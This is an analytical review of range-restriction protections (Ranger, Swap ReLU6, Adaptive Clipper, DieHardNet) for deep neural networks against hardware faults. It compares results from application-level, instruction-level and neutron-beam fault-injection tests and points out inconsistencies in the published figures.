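Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, give an example of why Ranger limits the outputs of other layers as well as those of activation functions. In the example, the output of one activation function never exceeds 10 and that of the next never exceeds 1,000. A pooling layer between them should output 2, but a fault changes this to 1,026. If only the activation functions are limited, the error passes through the next convolution and can become 1,000 in every channel. Pooling cannot produce a value above its largest input, so Ranger applies the limit of 10 there too, which reduces the faulty value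 to 10.

In tests with single bit flips, Ranger lowered the average share of faults that changed the answers of six image classifiers from 14.92% to 0.44%. It increased the amount of arithmetic by about 0.5% and did not reduce accuracy. The tests suited the method, because flips in the high bits of 32-bit fixed-point numbers cause the large errors that Ranger's limits remove. Chen and colleagues also assumed that control logic never fails, and they injected no faults into the last layer, where limits do not help.

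Swap ReLU6 comes from Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*. It replaces the usual activation function with

ReLU6(x) = min(max(0, x), 6)

and applies it before the normalisation layer instead of after. The original method also trains the network with simulated faults, and the new order keeps huge errors from distorting the averages that the normalisation layers learn. The faults were blocks of wrong values based on beam tests and RTL simulations, because single bit flips had no visible effect on training. With all three changes, accuracy under faults rose by about 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

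The benefit depended on the fault model even for this one protection. In instruction-level tests, single bit flips caused almost no wrong answers in the protected networks. Random values across a warp still caused some, and on CIFAR-100 the protection reduced these errors by a factor of only 3.2.

Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, in *Enhancing the Reliability of Split Computing Deep Neural Networks*, designed Adaptive Clipper for networks whose first layers run on a mobile device and the rest on a server. It finds its limits much as Ranger does, then retrains the network so that the weights adapt to them. They tested it only with faults in weights, where Adaptive Clipper and Swap ReLU6 prevented more wrong classifications than Ranger. They attribute this to retraining.

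The three methods cannot correct a wrong value within the limits, such as the zeros that made up half the corrupted values in Tung and colleagues' simulations. They also leave control signals unprotected, including those in the upper rows of Gemmini's array that Tonetto and colleagues found most harmful. A fault model with many large errors should therefore make these protections look better than one with many small errors or zeros.

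### Bit flips against stuck registers and arithmetic units

In 2024, Esposito and three colleagues compared all three protections in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*. They used LeNet-5 to read handwritten digits, and MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

At the application level, a version of PyTorchFI flipped single bits in weights and, in separate tests, many bits in weights or activations. At the instruction level, a version of NVBitFI simulated stuck bits in registers and at the inputs and outputs of functional units (a GPU's arithmetic circuits), for one chosen thread on one multiprocessor. The instruction-level tests comprised 10,496 runs for registers and 1,536 for functional units, and took about 96 hours. The application-level tests took three hours, but on a different computer.

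At most 10% of application-level faults were critical, compared with up to 31% of instruction-level faults. The instruction-level share was up to three times the application-level share for the unprotected MobileNetV2 and almost twice for LeNet-5, but the two were nearly the same for ResNet-18. Only stuck registers caused crashes, in up to 47.5% of cases for MobileNetV2, mainly through illegal memory accesses.

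These figures compare different kinds of fault, because a flipped weight stands for a memory fault and a stuck functional unit does not. The researchers tried to make the comparison fairer by matching the error rates. For each stuck-at fault, they counted how often the bit differed from its correct value and divided this by the number of times the program used the register. The rates went up to 10^−5, and the tests with many bit flips used rates from this range. For a single thread's register, the rate should often be much higher, because a stuck bit can be wrong for a large share of the values that pass through, so the denominator presumably covers many more operations.

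Even at equal rates, a stuck bit in one thread does not scatter errors the way random flips do. The experiments with stuck registers also produced no results for rates between 10^−6 and 10^−5, which the researchers attribute to crashes. The accuracy figures for registers therefore do not cover the faults that stopped the program.

### Checking the winners

The paper concludes that moving from application-level to instruction-level tests "changes completely the ranking" of the protections. Its main example is MobileNetV2. According to the results section, Swap ReLU6 reduced critical errors most in the application-level tests and Adaptive Clipper reduced them most in the instruction-level tests, but the conclusion reverses the two protections.

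The published table doesn't show which version is right, because it gives accuracy under faults rather than the share of critical errors. But it can be used to check the ranking separately. The next table lists the most accurate version of each network, with the unprotected network's accuracy in brackets.

| Fault model and bit error rate | LeNet-5 | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips in activations, below 10^−6 | Adaptive Clipper, 95.7% (83.6%) | Ranger, 71.6% (71.2%) | Ranger, 80.6% (76.8%) |
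| Flips in activations, 10^−6 to 10^−5 | Adaptive Clipper, 94.0% (75.1%) | Ranger, 68.1% (67.4%) | Ranger, 80.4% (74.0%) |
| Flips in weights, below 10^−6 | Ranger, 97.4% (95.4%) | Swap ReLU6, 84.1% (76.4%) | Ranger, 74.9% (65.8%) |
| Flips in weights, 10^−6 to 10^−5 | Adaptive Clipper, 95.0% (75.5%) | Swap ReLU6, 81.6% (66.6%) | Ranger, 43.9% (30.7%) |
| Stuck registers, below 10^−6 | Ranger and unprotected, 98.0% | Ranger, 78.0% (73.0%) | unprotected, 87.1% |
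| Stuck functional units, below 10^−6 | Ranger, 96.0% (93.6%) | Ranger, 75.2% (58.3%) | Ranger, 82.0% (80.3%) |
| Stuck functional units, 10^−6 to 10^−5 | Adaptive Clipper, 91.6% (86.2%) | Ranger, 68.5% (34.3%) | Swap ReLU6, 71.7% (67.3%) |

Ranger came first in seven of the 12 application-level comparisons and, counting the tie, in six of the nine instruction-level ones. An engineer who wanted one protection for all three networks would choose Ranger from either set of results. For LeNet-5, Ranger and Adaptive Clipper each came first in some comparisons at both levels, and they were never much more than three points apart.

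For MobileNetV2, the protection that performs best depends on whether the flips are in weights or activations, although both tests are at the application level. Flips in activations favour Ranger, as do the stuck-at faults. But the activation test greatly underestimates Ranger's benefit. It shows an improvement of less than one point, whereas Ranger doubled the network's accuracy when functional units failed at the higher rate. This is the opposite of the paper's general claim that application-level tests make protections look too good.

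The ranking reverses most clearly for ResNet-18. Ranger was the most accurate version in all four application-level rows, but the least accurate with stuck functional units at the higher error rate. Its accuracy there was 42.5%, almost 25 points below the unprotected network. It is unclear why limiting activations would do so much harm. The researchers grouped the faults by the error rate they caused, so the four versions may not have been tested with the same faults in each row. Swap ReLU6 was more accurate at the higher error rate (71.7%) than at the lower one (65.9%), which suggests that some rows contain few faults or very different ones.

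The reversal also depends on the measure of success. If the protections are ranked by how few percentage points of accuracy they lose to faults, Swap ReLU6 comes first in all four application-level rows and in two of the three instruction-level rows, one of them by only 0.01 points. The ranking then hardly changes between the levels. However, ResNet-18 with Swap ReLU6 was only 72.8% accurate without faults, compared with 88.1% for the unprotected network and for Ranger, and few engineers would accept that loss in normal use.

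Two of the fault-free accuracies listed for MobileNetV2 in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* are probably wrong. With Adaptive Clipper, the accuracy is 76.40% in the application-level half of the table and 84.13% in the instruction-level half. With Swap ReLU6, the figures are 82.46% and 72.80%. Fault-free accuracy should not depend on the injection tool, and 84.13% and 72.80% are also the values listed for ResNet-18. The preprint and the accepted manuscript have the same figures.

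If someone only copied two cells from the wrong rows, the accuracies under faults are still valid. If the team tested the wrong networks, the instruction-level results for these two protections on MobileNetV2 are useless. Ranger's improvement over the unprotected MobileNetV2 holds in either case, because the fault-free figures for those two versions match. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than the paper makes: the best protection can change with the fault model but often stays the same.

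### Whether the lower level is closer to the truth

The researchers consider the instruction-level results more accurate because the injection happens closer to the hardware, but they had no beam test or RTL simulation to check this. Their argument is reasonable for faults that corrupt addresses, which application-level tools leave out. It is weaker for the spread of errors, because the simulated fault affected only one thread, while a defect in a real functional unit can corrupt the work of all the many threads it serves. They also did not simulate faults in the scheduler.

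Guerrero Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and Sonza Reorda (2025), in *Effective Fault Effects Evaluation for Permanent Faults in GPUs executing DNNs*, also found that faults injected closer to the hardware can lower accuracy more than changes to a network's parameters. This supports the finding about severity, but not the one about rankings. It is not independent evidence, since all three researchers worked on the 2024 comparison.

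In a larger study by the same group, *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2025) tested five protections on five networks: the three activation limits, a median filter, and a method that computes every output three times and takes a majority vote. They again injected errors at the application level, comparing single bit flips in weights with errors confined to blocks of a layer's output. The block errors imitate a faulty GPU arithmetic unit working on tiles of a matrix.

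How well a protection worked again depended on the error model and the network. ResNet-18 with Swap ReLU6 lost at most 13% of its accuracy with flips in weights, but more than 35% with the block errors. Methods that limit activations still did best overall, and the researchers recommend Adaptive Clipper and Ranger as the best compromises between protection and overhead.

The weight test probably favoured methods that limit values. It flipped only bits 19 to 31 of FP32 numbers, and eight of those 13 bits are in the exponent, compared with eight of all 32. Exponent flips cause the large errors that limits remove, but they were the rarest kind in the gate-level GPU simulations. The study also calls single flips in weights "hardware-aware", whereas the 2024 comparison used them as its example of a method that ignores the hardware.

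### A protected network in the neutron beam

A beam test shows how far a protection's simulated benefits can differ from its real ones. Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, extended Swap ReLU6 with a filter that removes NaN values. They compared the result, DieHardNet, with an unprotected ResNet-44 at two levels of simulation and in a neutron beam.

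| Test | Measure | Reduction with DieHardNet |
|---|---|---|
| Application level, CIFAR-10 | accuracy lost to faults | from 18.20 to 5.92 points, a factor of 3.1 |
| Instruction level, CIFAR-10 | share of critical errors | from 10.65% to 0.10%, a factor of 106 |
| Beam, older Pascal GPU | rate of critical errors | factor of 3.5 |
| Beam, newer Ampere GPU, ECC off | rate of critical errors | factor of 1.2 |
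| Beam, newer Ampere GPU, ECC on | rate of critical errors | factor of 2.7 |

The instruction-level test overestimated the benefit by a factor of 30 to 90 relative to the beam tests without ECC. The application-level test came much closer, perhaps because it used error shapes observed in hardware. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the two tests measured different things and the researchers chose the size of the simulated errors. Still, the comparison is good evidence that injecting faults closer to the hardware does not necessarily give a more accurate estimate. The beam experiment covered only one protection, so it cannot show which of several is best.

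It also showed a drawback that tests with a fixed number of faults per run miss. The NaN filter increased register use by 16.4%, which left more for the neutrons to hit. On the Ampere GPU without ECC, tolerable errors became 34.5% more frequent. If NaN is as rare among transient errors as Tung and colleagues found it to be among permanent ones, the filter catches few errors to make up for this.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also rank DieHardNet against other protections by the share of critical errors each prevents. Ranger prevents 98.96% and DieHardNet 93.22%, but the researchers point out that Ranger's figure comes from simulated single bit flips. ABED, which checks convolutions with checksums, prevents 87.5%, and SmartPooling, another method that restricts values, prevents 85.9%. These last two figures come from beam tests.

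The 93.22% that DieHardNet reports does not belong in this ranking. According to the text, it is the difference between the protected network's critical and tolerable error rates, not the improvement over the unprotected network. The measured improvements correspond to preventing 72%, 16% and 63% of critical errors, which would put DieHardNet below both ABED and SmartPooling.
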